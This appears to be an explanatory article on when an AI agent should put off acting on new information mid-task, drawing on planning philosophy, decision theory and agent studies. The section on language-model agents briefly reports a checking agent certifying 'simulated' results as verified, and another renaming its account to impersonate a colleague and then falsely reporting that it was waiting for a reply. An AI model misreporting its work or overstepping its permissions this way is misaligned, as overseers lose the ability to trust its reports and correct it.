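# When an AI Agent Should Defer Adopting New Beliefs or Goals Mid-Task

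## What it means to defer a new belief or goal

In artificial intelligence and the philosophy of action, an agent is anything, such as a person, robot or computer program, that has goals and acts on a changing world to further them. Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that an intelligent agent can also learn from its surroundings. It may learn something new halfway through a task. To defer a new belief or goal is to hold it without letting it alter the current action until a specified time or event, or until the agent can safely stop. Deferring is sometimes prudent, but it can also lead the agent to spend time on work that will have to be thrown away.

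In an invented example, a software agent is moving 1,000 customer records from a company's old database to a new one, in batches of 50. It has moved 600 and is partway through the thirteenth batch when it receives a message that the new database stores dates in a format the company's billing software cannot read.

### Four steps between the news and the response

For the message to have its full effect, the agent has to notice it and then believe it. Believing it here means only that the agent treats the claim as true when it picks later actions, whether or not a program has beliefs in the way a person does. The belief then has to change the agent's plan, the steps it has adopted for getting the job done. For example, the agent might now convert the dates before moving the remaining 400 records. Some messages also change the goal, the state of affairs the agent is trying to bring about. The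 goal in the example is a complete and usable copy of the records in the new database. A date error doesn't change that goal, but a message that the company had cancelled the new database would.

An agent can put off any one of these steps while it gets on with others:

- It can defer noticing, by reading its messages only between batches. This is crude, since an agent that has not read a message cannot tell whether it is urgent. Some software imposes it anyway. Most programming languages for belief-desire-intention agents (programs that represent those three attitudes explicitly) either suspend the agent until an action completes or leave the programmer to track the action's progress, according to *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020).
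- It can defer believing. The agent pauses the move as a precaution, treats the message as unconfirmed, and opens a few of the moved records to look at the dates. Its plan has changed before its belief has.
- It can believe the message entirely and still finish the thirteenth batch, because half a batch would be harder to sort out than a whole one with bad dates.
- It can defer the change of goal. Told that the company has cancelled the new database, the agent stops loading records but deletes nothing, and keeps the old goal open until a manager confirms.

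Researchers on goal reasoning, the study of agents that choose and change their own goals, already have a strategy named "defer", but it can mean postponing the old goal instead of the new one. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, built a simulated rescue boat that keeps its goals in a stack and always pursues the top one. If the boat comes across a survivor while surveying a coast, it puts a rescue goal on top and switches to it immediately. The survey goal becomes "deferred" and stays in the stack until the rescue is over. In the record-moving case, the agent may have to postpone the new goal instead. In both cases, the agent needs some way to hold a goal without pursuing it.

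### Language-model agents, and news that changes nothing

Much of the recent evidence comes from language-model agents. A language model produces text, and it cannot touch a database by itself. Willison defines an agent of this kind as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a request, known as a tool call, which names an operation and its details: write these 50 records, say. The surrounding program, or harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads. Then the model writes its next request. *When to Intervene?* (2026) puts the loop in a formula:

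$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\leq t})$$

Here $a_{t+1}$ is the next action, $g$ is the goal, and $\tau_{\leq t}$ is the record of everything the agent has reasoned, done and observed up to step $t$. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible next action, and the agent samples from these probabilities.

Under this formula, a message that the harness has put into the record is an input to every later choice. The basic loop has no separate place for messages that should wait, so either the harness must hold the message back, or the model must read it at each step and refrain from acting on it until the right moment.

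These agents sometimes complete some of the four steps without the others, though mostly by accident. An agent may miss a change. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that type into the wrong page because they believe an earlier click succeeded. An agent may also fail to update its beliefs after a change. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a test in which the environment shifts partway through, agents gave identical assessments before and after the shift in 36.3% of the eligible episodes.

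The gap between belief and plan is clearest in an experiment by Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They took computer tasks that a model could already solve and broke one assumption behind the solution, for instance by making a folder read-only, while keeping the goal unchanged and reachable. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed that something had changed about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Most of the difference arose at the stage in between, where the agent works out what has changed.

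In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. On one set of tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs and used it in 37–50% of cases. This evidence is harder to interpret. An agent might leave a planted solution alone because copying it looks like cheating.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, evidence against the agent's mistake appeared before the failure was discovered. In 41 of those 68, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged; one checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in 7. A language model did the labelling, and no human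 annotators checked the labels. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents in successful runs make good use of similar evidence.

I would be a mistake to call any of this deferral.

Calling this deferral would be a mistake because deferral needs a condition for returning to the news, and these agents had none on record. *STT-Arena* (2026) has a better name for what many of them do, "stale-state execution", in which the agent keeps calling the same tools with much the same details after the world has changed. For a few steps, its log can look just like that of an agent finishing its batch on purpose. The difference appears at the end of the batch, when the deferring agent returns to the message.

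### Intentions, commitments and commits

An agent halfway through a task has an intention as well as goals and beliefs. An intention is a plan or goal the agent has settled on, which shapes its later choices until it completes or drops it. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, give the example of a woman who plans to attend a meeting. She starts working out how to get there, stops considering options that would make her miss it, and arranges the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. She would do none of this if she merely wished to attend. They use the word "plan" only for what an agent has adopted, not for the recipes it knows.

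Commitment is the degree to which an agent keeps an intention without reopening the question of whether to carry it out. Reopening that question is reconsideration. Cariani distinguishes it from revision, which means making beliefs, goals and plans fit together again after the agent has accepted something new. The record-moving agent might read the message, ask itself whether to carry on, and conclude that it should. It has then reconsidered its plan without revising it. If it decides to convert the dates first, it also has to revise, because the finishing time it promised is now wrong and the order of the remaining batches may be too. Besides new beliefs, Cariani lists new options (somebody offers the agent a conversion tool) and changed desires (the company no longer wants the new database) as reasons to reopen an intention.

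In databases, a transaction is a group of operations that takes effect completely or not at all. If each batch of 50 records is a transaction and the agent abandons the thirteenth batch after 23 records, the new database holds 600 records, not 623. Commit is the moment when a transaction, or any other action, takes lasting effect. It is different from commitment, because an agent can be determined to finish a batch that has not yet taken effect.

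### Five responses, and what should decide between them

When the message arrives, the agent has roughly these choices:

- Act at once: abandon the thirteenth batch and start converting dates.
- Check first: look at some of the moved records, or ask the sender, before changing anything further.
- Wait for a safe stopping point, meaning a moment at which stopping leaves nothing half done that causes harm. The gap after the thirteenth batch may be one.
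- Finish all 1,000 records and repair the dates afterwards.
- Ignore the message.

An agent that checks a message before accepting it defers the belief, while an agent that waits or finishes its current work first defers the change of plan. Ignoring the message is not deferral, because the agent never returns to it, but it can still be right, for example if the message concerns a different database.

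Whether an agent should defer a new belief or goal depends largely on how reliable the new information is. An automatic test that has just failed on the new database deserves more trust than an unsigned note in a shared channel. A false report does little harm if the agent only pauses to check it, but much more if the agent acts on it and converts 600 correct records into the wrong format.

The news also has to bear on the task, and a change to data the agent has used may not. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, describe an agent that has proposed a refund of £80, under a limit of £100, and is waiting for approval. Meanwhile, something the agent read earlier may change. A change to the customer's display name is irrelevant to whether the refund is due, and a limit of £90 still allows it. But if the limit falls to £50, or another worker has already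 paid the refund, the agent no longer has a justification for paying and must not go ahead.

Messages from users need the same sorting. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) observes that people interrupt long tasks to look at partial results, correct errors or revise the goal. The agent system in *Apodex 1.1* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of message. A clarification that leaves the requirements unchanged updates the affected parts of the plan. A material change of objective starts a new task, which reuses any earlier work that is still valid. A question gets a short answer while the work continues.

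Whether anyone can undo the next step matters at least as much. As long as the old database keeps its copies, a second pass can fix a bad date in the new one. If the next step deletes the old copies, the agent should check before taking it, even on a fairly weak report. Rewinding the agent itself doesn't help much either. Wang and colleagues recount a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would have left the account with the wrong name.

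Finally, other people may be relying on the work, which can change what counts as a safe place to stop. If the sales staff switched to the new database this morning, 400 missing customers may do more harm than 1,000 unreadable dates, so finishing looks better than before. If the billing software reads the new database at six o'clock, the agent has until then. These considerations can favor different choices, but if the agent can estimate how likely and how harmful each outcome is, it can calculate which choice is better.

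### Three fields with three questions

The theory of deferral draws on database engineering, the logic of belief revision and the philosophy of planning. Database engineers ask which operations must take effect together, and whether a write may still commit when somebody has changed the data since the program read it. Their standard checks detect the change but do not determine whether it matters to the decision, a gap that Lyu and colleagues set out to fill. Logicians of belief revision ask what else an agent must give up to keep its beliefs consistent once it accepts a new sentence. Some of their models let the agent reject the sentence outright, but the standard ones do not address when to accept it, since they do not represent time explicitly (*Logic of Belief Revision*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). Philosophers of planning come closest to the question of timing, since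 they ask when an agent should reopen a plan it has settled on. Bratman and colleagues start from the fact that thinking takes time and the world can change while the agent thinks. An agent that reopens its plan at every surprise gets little use from it, but one that hardly ever does so will miss changes that ought to stop it.

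## Philosophical arguments for keeping a plan

An agent that could think instantly and effortlessly would hardly need plans, because it could work out the best action at every moment. People can't, and Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons why they decide things in advance. They may not have time to deliberate when they need to act, and they have to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions.

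In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and needs a way to get to the airport. He rules out the afternoon limousine because he already plans to meet an old friend then. That leaves a cab or a bus, which he compares on speed, convenience and cost. His two earlier decisions have reduced what he has to consider, and his spouse can plan to meet him when he arrives.

This only works if the plan mostly stays the same. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best at present, which gives no reason to act once the facts turn out differently. Bratman thinks this leaves out the effort of reconsidering. If he reconsiders the flight, he has to reconsider the cab and his spouse's evening too. So it can be reasonable for him to carry out a plan even if it would have been reasonable to drop it had he stopped to think about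 it.

Some news forces a person to reconsider a plan, since nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe is impossible. Other news, such as an extra reason to carry out the plan, gives no cause to reconsider. The difficult cases lie in between. For example, someone who has chosen the theater over a piano concert arrives to find that the tickets cost more than expected but are still affordable. Reconsidering might change their mind, but the improvement might not justify the time spent thinking.

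### The filter and its override

Bratman and colleagues turned these ideas into a design for an artificial agent. One process looks for ways to carry out the agent's current plans, and another proposes new options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. A compatibility filter removes the options that conflict with existing plans and passes the rest on for deliberation. A filter override runs alongside it and specifies when the agent should consider a conflicting option anyway. If an option meets one of these conditions, the agent suspends the conflicting part of its plan and weighs it against the new option. It may still decide to keep the old plan.

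Stopping to convert dates conflicts with the record-moving agent's plan to load the next batch, so the filter would normally remove that option. An override condition such as "any report that the moved data is unusable" would let the agent consider it anyway.

Their own example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a terminal with a faulty display, assumes that the picture tube has burned out, and brings a replacement. Six things might then happen:

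| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | How it turns out |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Yes | Turning it up is far cheaper than a new tube, so thinking again pays |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | The plan improves, but by less than the thinking cost |
| The old tube is repairable, but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Rosie replaces it as planned, and the thinking was wasted |
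| There is a spare tube on site, worse than Rosie's | No | Nothing lost |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | No | Rosie misses a worthwhile improvement |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would hold up important work | No | Rosie was right to carry on |

In the last case, Rosie installs the inferior tube. Bratman and colleagues don't count this against the design, because deliberating and switching would together have been worse than keeping to the plan.

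The override has to take less computation than the deliberation it might trigger, or the filter saves nothing. It must therefore sometimes be wrong, because the agent can't be certain that deliberating would be worthwhile without knowing the outcome, which it can usually learn only by deliberating. An agent with a perfect override would not need to deliberate about conflicting options, since it could adopt the new option whenever the override fired.

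A designer can choose which mistakes the agent makes more often. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably look into every alternative to replacing one, even though some of this effort will be wasted. If one tube is much like another, Rosie should ignore the spare, even if that means occasionally missing a better one. Bratman and colleagues also suggest that the agent might adjust the override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. But Cariani points out that when deliberation takes few enough resources, an agent can do without the filter and compare all its options every time.

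### Habits of reconsidering

People seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan, and Bratman says that anyone who regularly did so would get "hopelessly tangled up". Instead, people rely on habits, such as noticing some kinds of problem and passing over others. Bratman considers it reasonable for a person to follow such a habit on a particular occasion if the habit can be expected to serve that person's desires well enough over time, even if reconsidering on that occasion would have helped.

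A tendency to keep plans also makes coordination easier. If I know that you rarely back out of lunch, I am more willing to arrange lunch with you and go out of my way to be there. Similarly, a writer who knows that they won't use every setback as an excuse to abandon a book has more reason to make sacrifices for its early chapters.

Justifying a habit by its results has a well-known problem, which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised against the view that people should follow moral rules because the rules have good consequences. If a person can see that breaking a rule would have better consequences this time, following it looks like "superstitious rule-worship". The same objection seems to apply to an agent that sticks to its plan out of habit when it can see that it ought to stop.

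Bratman answers that the agent's habits settle only the unclear cases. If it is obvious to the agent that reconsidering would be worthwhile, and it has no special reason to distrust its own judgment, then it must reconsider, whatever its habits are. This seems right to me, but it depends heavily on what counts as obvious.

A false but confidently worded message can make it seem obvious that a task should stop. In that case, the argument for keeping the plan depends mostly on Bratman's exception for agents with reason to distrust their own judgment.

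### Cariani's rule

Bratman and colleagues left the contents of the override open. Cariani proposes to fill them in with what he calls known determinants of desirability: features that make an option better or worse, and that the agent can read off at little or no cost. The agent should reconsider when, on at least one such feature,

$$d_i(\text{rival}) - d_i(\text{current}) > \tau_i$$

Here $d_i$ is an option's score on feature $i$, where higher is better, and $\tau_i$ is the threshold for that feature.

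Cariani works through an example in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by filling holes. The agent sees a 2-point hole four tiles away and a 5-point hole six tiles away, and it chooses the 5-point hole. Then a 7-point hole appears, worth 2 points more than the one it chose. If the threshold for points is 1, the agent reconsiders its choice, and if the threshold is 3, it keeps its plan.

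Under the rule, the agent compares only options that answer the same question, in this case which hole to fill next. If a new option answers a question on which the agent has no plan yet, the agent sets it aside until it reaches that question in ordinary planning.

Cariani reaches this rule by criticizing the alternatives. The simplest one compares points alone, so it applies to only one kind of task. Suppose an agent has 99 points, wants to reach 100 as soon as possible, and is heading for a 5-point hole when a 1-point hole opens beside the agent. An agent following the simplest rule would ignore the new hole because it is worth less, although filling it would finish the job sooner. Cariani's rule can count reaching 100 as a feature in its own right. Another alternative has the agent reconsider at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed.

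Comparing the overall desirability of each option would avoid both problems. But deliberation is mostly working out overall desirability, so this override would take about as much computation as the deliberation it is supposed to avoid. Cariani also considers treating the decision to deliberate as a choice with its own estimated value. In one version, the agent keeps its current hole if that hole is nearer than the average distance to a location on the grid, divided by the estimated number of new holes. This rule takes little computation, but it ignores the new holes' value and distance. Cariani adds that it is just a simple test of the surroundings, and that calling it reasoning about reasoning explains very little.

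Cariani's own rule has some gaps. A large enough advantage on any single feature triggers it, so adding features tends to trigger it more often unless the thresholds also rise. It also assumes that the agent has reliable scores that take little effort to obtain. In the record-moving case, the relevant feature might be the number of records the billing software can read, and receiving a message that the number is zero does not establish that it is. Cariani did not test the rule in simulations, and he calls for comparisons with rival rules.

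### Does an intention add a reason?

One objection to these arguments is that deciding to do something can't make it a better thing to do. Suppose the record-moving agent misreads the speeds of two conversion tools, picks the slower one, and discovers the mistake before running either. If its intention counted as a reason, the agent would have some reason to use the slower tool just because it had chosen it, and that reason could outweigh a small enough difference in speed. Philosophers call this way of creating a reason bootstrapping.

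Philosophers disagree about how widely the bootstrapping objection applies. Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, lists Schroeder and Korsgaard among those who think that intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means to it. Scanlon and Chang think an intention can do this only when the person's other reasons leave more than one option open. Bratman and Broome reject both views, and Brunero offers a new version of the objection against both. A defender of intentions as reasons could reply that discovering the mistake provides a new and stronger reason to drop the plan. That would give the right answer about the conversion tools, but it wouldn't show that the original decision had added any reason to follow the plan.

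Bratman can defend stable plans without winning this argument. He holds that intentions supply "framework reasons" that determine which options an agent considers. These reasons get their force from how well the whole practice of planning serves the agent's desires. The agent can therefore require a sizable advantage before it reopens a plan, as under Cariani's threshold. Once it has reopened the plan, it shouldn't favor the old option just because it was already chosen. But it should still count the disadvantages of switching, such as the trouble caused to colleagues who have arranged their day around the plan.

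### Persistence and sunk costs

Another objection is that sticking to plans is just the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people let money or effort they can't recover influence what they do next. Doody, in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* (2020), gives a test for whether someone is honoring a sunk cost. A man has paid $100 for an opera ticket and no longer feels like going. He is honoring a sunk cost if he goes but would have stayed at home had he found the same ticket in the street.

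The same test works for the record-moving agent. Suppose it has moved 600 of 1,000 records when somebody offers it a slightly better database. Finishing means moving 400 more, while starting again means moving all 1,000. Counting that difference is not a fallacy, because all of that work lies in the future. If the agent would still finish had it found the 600 records already in place, the effort it has spent is not its reason for continuing.

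Doody also shows that honoring sunk costs is different from following through on an intention. A person might buy the ticket only to have the option of going, without deciding to go, and still feel some pressure to use it on the night. People can also follow through on an intention when they have no sunk costs. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025), a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, describes a study in which adults and children chose between two goals and saw the costs either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to stick with their choice once they saw the costs, although they had not yet invested anything in it.

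Holton and colleagues suggest three ways such stubbornness could be useful. It saves mental effort, because a person who has decided on lasagne can ignore the ingredients for everything else. It protects a decision from passing temptations, such as the takeout restaurant on the way home. It can also supply motivation when the real benefits are distant or abstract. People may start a game of football for the exercise or the company, but they want to win once they are playing.

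The argument about effort applies most easily to software, since computation also takes time and money. The argument about temptation applies only if something in the agent's surroundings tends to draw it away from its plan, and the argument about motivation may not apply at all. Even for people, these are proposals about why commitment might be beneficial over a lifetime. In laboratory tasks, excessive commitment usually lowers performance, and the review leaves open whether people can adjust their commitment to suit their circumstances.

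Its evidence on what people monitor is more directly useful. In one experiment, participants worked toward a goal while receiving information about its value and the value of the alternatives. They responded more to a fall in the value of their own goal than to an equal rise in the value of another, and the longer they pursued a goal, the more they ignored the others. An artificial agent could similarly compare its current plan with a stored standard, such as the expected rate of progress, and consider alternatives only when the plan falls short. This would take less computation than checking every alternative, as Cariani's rule requires, but the agent would miss a much better option that appeared while its plan was going well.

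Doody goes further and defends some cases of honoring sunk costs. He argues that people depend on being seen as good teammates, so they can reasonably want to tell a plausible story in which their past choices didn't turn out badly. This is a poor reason for a software agent to persist, because its users need to hear about its mistakes. The Prindle Institute (2022) describes a benefit that applies better to agents. If your friends know that you hate to waste a ticket, buying one in advance helps convince them that you will turn up.

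### Agents that bind themselves in advance

An agent can sometimes gain by deciding in advance not to respond to certain information. Bratman discusses Gregory Kavka's puzzle, in which a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you sick but won't kill you. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you have nothing to gain by drinking. But if you can foresee that you won't drink the toxin, it is hard to see how, at midnight, you could intend to drink it.

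Edward McClennen recommends a policy of carrying out such plans, since people who have the policy get the money. Bratman disagrees, because by the afternoon drinking obviously does no good. For machines, however, he conjectures that designers could build in whichever policy works best in the long run, even if it makes the machine drink. The designer chooses the policy and doesn't have to justify each act to the machine. The separation between choosing a policy and justifying each act is less clear for a language-model agent, which can read its instructions and reason about whether to make an exception.

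Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it chooses a policy from its starting point and keeps to it, even when later observations make a different action look better. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what such an agent should do when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. They worry that early AI systems with general abilities might rush into commitments to gain an advantage over one another, before they have thought of everything relevant.

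One example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or keep going ("dare"). Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if both dare. If her policy is to dare no matter what she sees, an ordinary opponent will foresee this and swerve. If she would swerve on seeing the opponent dare, the opponent will dare. So she does best by committing to dare even if she sees the opponent dare.

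Now suppose that with probability $p$ the opponent is "crazy" and dares whatever Alice's policy is. Her expected payoffs are

$$U(\text{always dare}) = -10p \qquad U(\text{swerve if the opponent dares}) = -1$$

Swerving is therefore better if $p$ is greater than 1/10. But Alice has never considered that her opponent might be crazy, so she commits to daring. Then she sees her opponent dare, and the possibility occurs to her.

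A closed-minded agent would ignore the new thought and keep daring. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given to crazy opponents at the start, had it thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best then. It doesn't treat its opponent's daring as evidence for a higher starting probability. If Alice settles on a probability of 0.2, always daring has an expected payoff of −2, so she swerves. If she settles on 0.05, the expected payoff is −0.5, so she keeps her commitment.

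One objection is that any way of revoking a commitment weakens it. A commitment in Chicken is valuable because the other driver expects it to hold. If an ordinary opponent can foresee that daring will make Alice reconsider and swerve, it will dare, and she will get −1 where a closed-minded driver would have got 0. Macé and colleagues accept this. They describe a variant that keeps the old policy whenever revising it would leave the agent open to exploitation, but an agent using it drives straight into the crazy opponents. They show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that its more informed self considers best from the start, and they prefer that it follow the policy.

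On the figures above, their preference is sound. With $p$ at 0.2, Alice loses 1 point in the 80% of games against ordinary opponents and saves 9 in the 20% against crazy ones, an average gain of 1 point per game. But this result depends on her estimate of $p$. If crazy opponents make up only 5% and somebody has persuaded her that they make up 20%, she loses an average of half a point per game by opening her mind. Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should set such probabilities. They also allow that an open-minded agent might sometimes choose to become closed-minded, for example because other agents can simulate a fixed policy more easily, which would make it a more effective commitment.

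## Calculating when a delayed response is worth its cost

Alice could lose points by being open to new information, because her opponent could foresee how she would respond to it. If nobody reacts to an ideal reasoner in this way, free information can't make it worse off on average. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, in response to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the puzzle, which asks why anyone should gather more evidence before betting on a horse if a probability based on little evidence is correct relative to that evidence. Frank Ramsey had already proved much the same thing in an unpublished note, and the logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

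### Good's theorem

Under Good's theorem, the expected utility of looking first and then choosing is at least as high as that of choosing straight away. (Expected utility is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) It holds under these conditions:

- The information is free, which means that it costs no money, time or lost opportunities.
- Getting it doesn't affect anything on which the success of the agent's options depends.
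- It arrives before the agent chooses, while every option is still open.
- The agent updates its probabilities correctly and then picks the option with the highest expected utility.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a $1 bet on a horse, Red Rum. Suppose you give Red Rum an even chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster then offers you a free forecast. You think there is a 40% chance that the tipster will predict a win, which would raise your estimate of Red Rum's chances to 80%. Otherwise the tipster will predict a loss, and your estimate will fall to 30%. You would bet if the tipster predicted a win, for an average gain of 60 cents, and keep your money if the tipster predicted a loss. Listening is therefore worth 0.4 × 60 = 24 cents.

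The general proof is short. Let $E_k$ be the possible results of looking, $H_i$ the ways the world might be, and $u_{ij}$ the utility of option $j$ if $H_i$ is true. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i, E_k)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i, E_k)\,u_{ij}$$

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best option for each result, while on the right it picks one option for all of them. The left option does at least as well as the right one for every result, so the left total is at least as large. Ahmed and Salow compare this to letting each US state have the tax scheme that suits it best, instead of imposing one scheme on the whole country.

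Information is worth nothing if the same option is best whatever the result. Good also applied the theorem to evidence the agent already holds, by treating a look at its own records as an observation. An agent with an unread message should therefore read it if doing so takes almost no time or resources.

### Why an agent might still defer

An agent that met all of Good's conditions would have no reason to defer anything. Each of the usual reasons for deferral arises when one of those conditions fails.

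Getting this information takes time because the agent has to think. The longer the record-moving agent spends working out what the message about dates means, the less time it has before the billing software reads the new database at six o'clock.

Switching costs break the condition that every option is still open. When the message arrives, the agent is partway through the thirteenth batch and can no longer choose not to start it. This is a reason to delay only the response. The agent may still lose nothing by reading and believing the message, and it can do both while it finishes the batch.

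When other people rely on the plan, changing it usually just takes more work, because they have to change their plans too. But sometimes they notice how readily the agent changes course and adjust their own behavior. The agent's openness to new information then affects the events its success depends on, as in Alice's game.

Finally, the agent may misuse new information. Ahmed and Salow cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos on how this can happen, including through taking a signal at face value, forgetting, wishful thinking and stubbornness. If an agent treats every confident message as certain, and most of them are false, it might do better not to read them.

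Ahmed and Salow argue that even a careful reasoner can end up worse off by looking at evidence. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in 60 directions. You can read the hand's position only to within one place. For 60 cents, you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the hand is at an odd position, or the same bet on even. Before you look, neither bet is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, looking rules out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those three are even, so you bet on even and lose. The same thing happens wherever the hand points, so you know in advance that looking will cost you 60 cents. You can't correct for this afterwards, because you can't tell whether your evidence was "52 to 54" or "51 to 53". Some philosophers deny that people can be ignorant of their own evidence like this, and Ahmed and Salow don't claim to settle the matter.

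They propose replacing "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. This doesn't always require learning the answer. For example, a bettor could program a computer to choose the bet based on a fact that only the computer can detect. The record-moving agent could have the new database reject any record whose date the billing software can't read. Each write would then depend on the date itself and much less on how the agent interprets a message.

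### Finish, stop or check

When no such arrangement is available, the agent has to weigh the cost of carrying on against the cost of stopping. Let $p$ be the probability that the report is true, $L$ the loss from each further step if it is, $k$ the number of steps to the next safe stopping point, and $C$ the extra cost of stopping now instead of there. Deferring is better when

$$p \times L \times k < C$$

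Suppose the record-moving agent has ten records left to write in the thirteenth batch. If the report is true, each record it writes will take somebody 2 minutes to repair. If the agent stops now, somebody will have to spend 15 minutes sorting out a partly loaded batch, whether or not the report is true. So $L = 2$, $k = 10$ and $C = 15$, and the agent should finish the batch if $p$, the probability that the report is true, is below 15/20, or 0.75. At 60%, finishing leads to an average of 12 minutes of repairs, which is less than 15, so the agent should finish. At 90%, the average is 18 minutes, so it should stop.

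The 640 records already in the new database don't affect the decision, since they will need the same repairs either way. The decision depends heavily on how many records remain before the stopping point. With seven left, the agent loses at most 14 minutes by finishing the batch, so it should finish even if it is certain that the report is true. Ignoring the message until the whole job was done, 360 records later, would be better than stopping at once only if $p$ were below about 2%.

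One irreversible step changes the answer completely. Suppose that, before it reaches the end of the batch, the agent will also delete the old copies of some records, and that if the report is true, recovering their dates will take another 200 minutes. Deferring is now better only when

$$p \times (2 \times 10 + 200) < 15$$

and the threshold falls from 75% to about 7%. The agent may be able to avoid this by changing the order of its work. If it can leave the deletion until after the stopping point, the threshold goes back to 75%.

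The agent can also pause and check the report. Suppose it can open a few of the moved records and try them in the billing software, which takes 2 minutes and always gives the right answer. It then loses the 15 minutes for stopping only if the report is true, so checking takes $2 + 15p$ minutes on average. When $p$ is 60%, that is 11 minutes, compared with 12 for finishing and 15 for stopping. The table gives the best choice for each range of $p$ and shows what happens if the check misses a real fault one time in five.

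| Situation | Finish the batch | Check first | Stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step reversible, perfect check | below 40% | 40–87% | above 87% |
| Every step reversible, check misses one fault in five | below 50% | 50–81% | above 81% |
| One irreversible step, perfect check | below 1% | 1–87% | above 87% |
| One irreversible step, check misses one fault in five | below 1% | 1–23% | above 23% |

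Before an irreversible step, a reliable check is worth making on almost any report. An unreliable check is much less useful, because a single missed fault wastes 220 minutes. If the agent thinks the report is 30% likely to be true before the check, an unreliable check that finds no fault shouldn't persuade it to go ahead.

A check is worth most when the agent is close to indifferent between finishing and stopping. In the reversible case, even a perfect check is never worth more than 3.75 minutes, so a 5-minute check would waste time at any value of $p$.

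### Thinking as an action

Checking a record is something the agent does in the world, but thinking about the message also takes time and may also change what the agent does. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating a computation as an action that changes only the agent's internal state, and choosing it in the same way as any other action. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, set out the account. At every moment, the agent has a default action, which is what it would do if it stopped thinking now. The value of a computation $S$ is

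$$V(S) = \Delta(S) - TC(|S|)$$

Here $\Delta(S)$ is the benefit, measured by how much the resulting action improves on the default. $TC(|S|)$ is the value lost by delaying action while the computation runs. The agent performs the computation with the highest expected value, repeats this until no computation has a positive expected value, and then acts.

In one example, a chief executive is about to close some factories but could first spend a week running a simulation. The value of the simulation is how good the resulting decision would be in a week, minus how good it would be to close the factories today. If the simulation is certain to support closing them, it has no benefit and delays the closures by a week.

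By Good's theorem, free information never hurts an ideal reasoner in expectation. For the same reason, the expected benefit of thinking is never negative, so only the cost of delay can make thinking a bad idea. Good later distinguished ordinary rationality from "type II" rationality, in which the agent maximizes expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberating.

Separating benefit from cost relies on the simplifying assumption that the best action stays the best while the agent thinks, and only loses value. That is reasonable for the chief executive if little will happen this week. It is less reasonable for an agent with a 6:00 deadline, because converting the dates might be the best plan at 5:30 and useless at 5:55.

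Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* applies the account to agents that already have a plan. By default, the agent takes the next step of its plan, and the only computation it can choose instead is to reconsider the plan. It estimates how much deliberation would improve its next step, subtracts the value lost to the delay, and deliberates only if the result is positive. In the paper's simulations, an agent using this rule outperformed agents that followed a fixed policy for when to reconsider.

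Suppose the record-moving agent would need a minute to think the message through. From similar cases, it estimates a 20% chance that doing so would change its mind, saving 4 minutes on average when it did. The expected benefit is 0.8 minutes, which is less than the minute spent thinking, so the agent should write the next record. If a change of mind would instead save 100 minutes because a deletion is coming up, the expected benefit is 20 minutes, and the agent should think the message through first.

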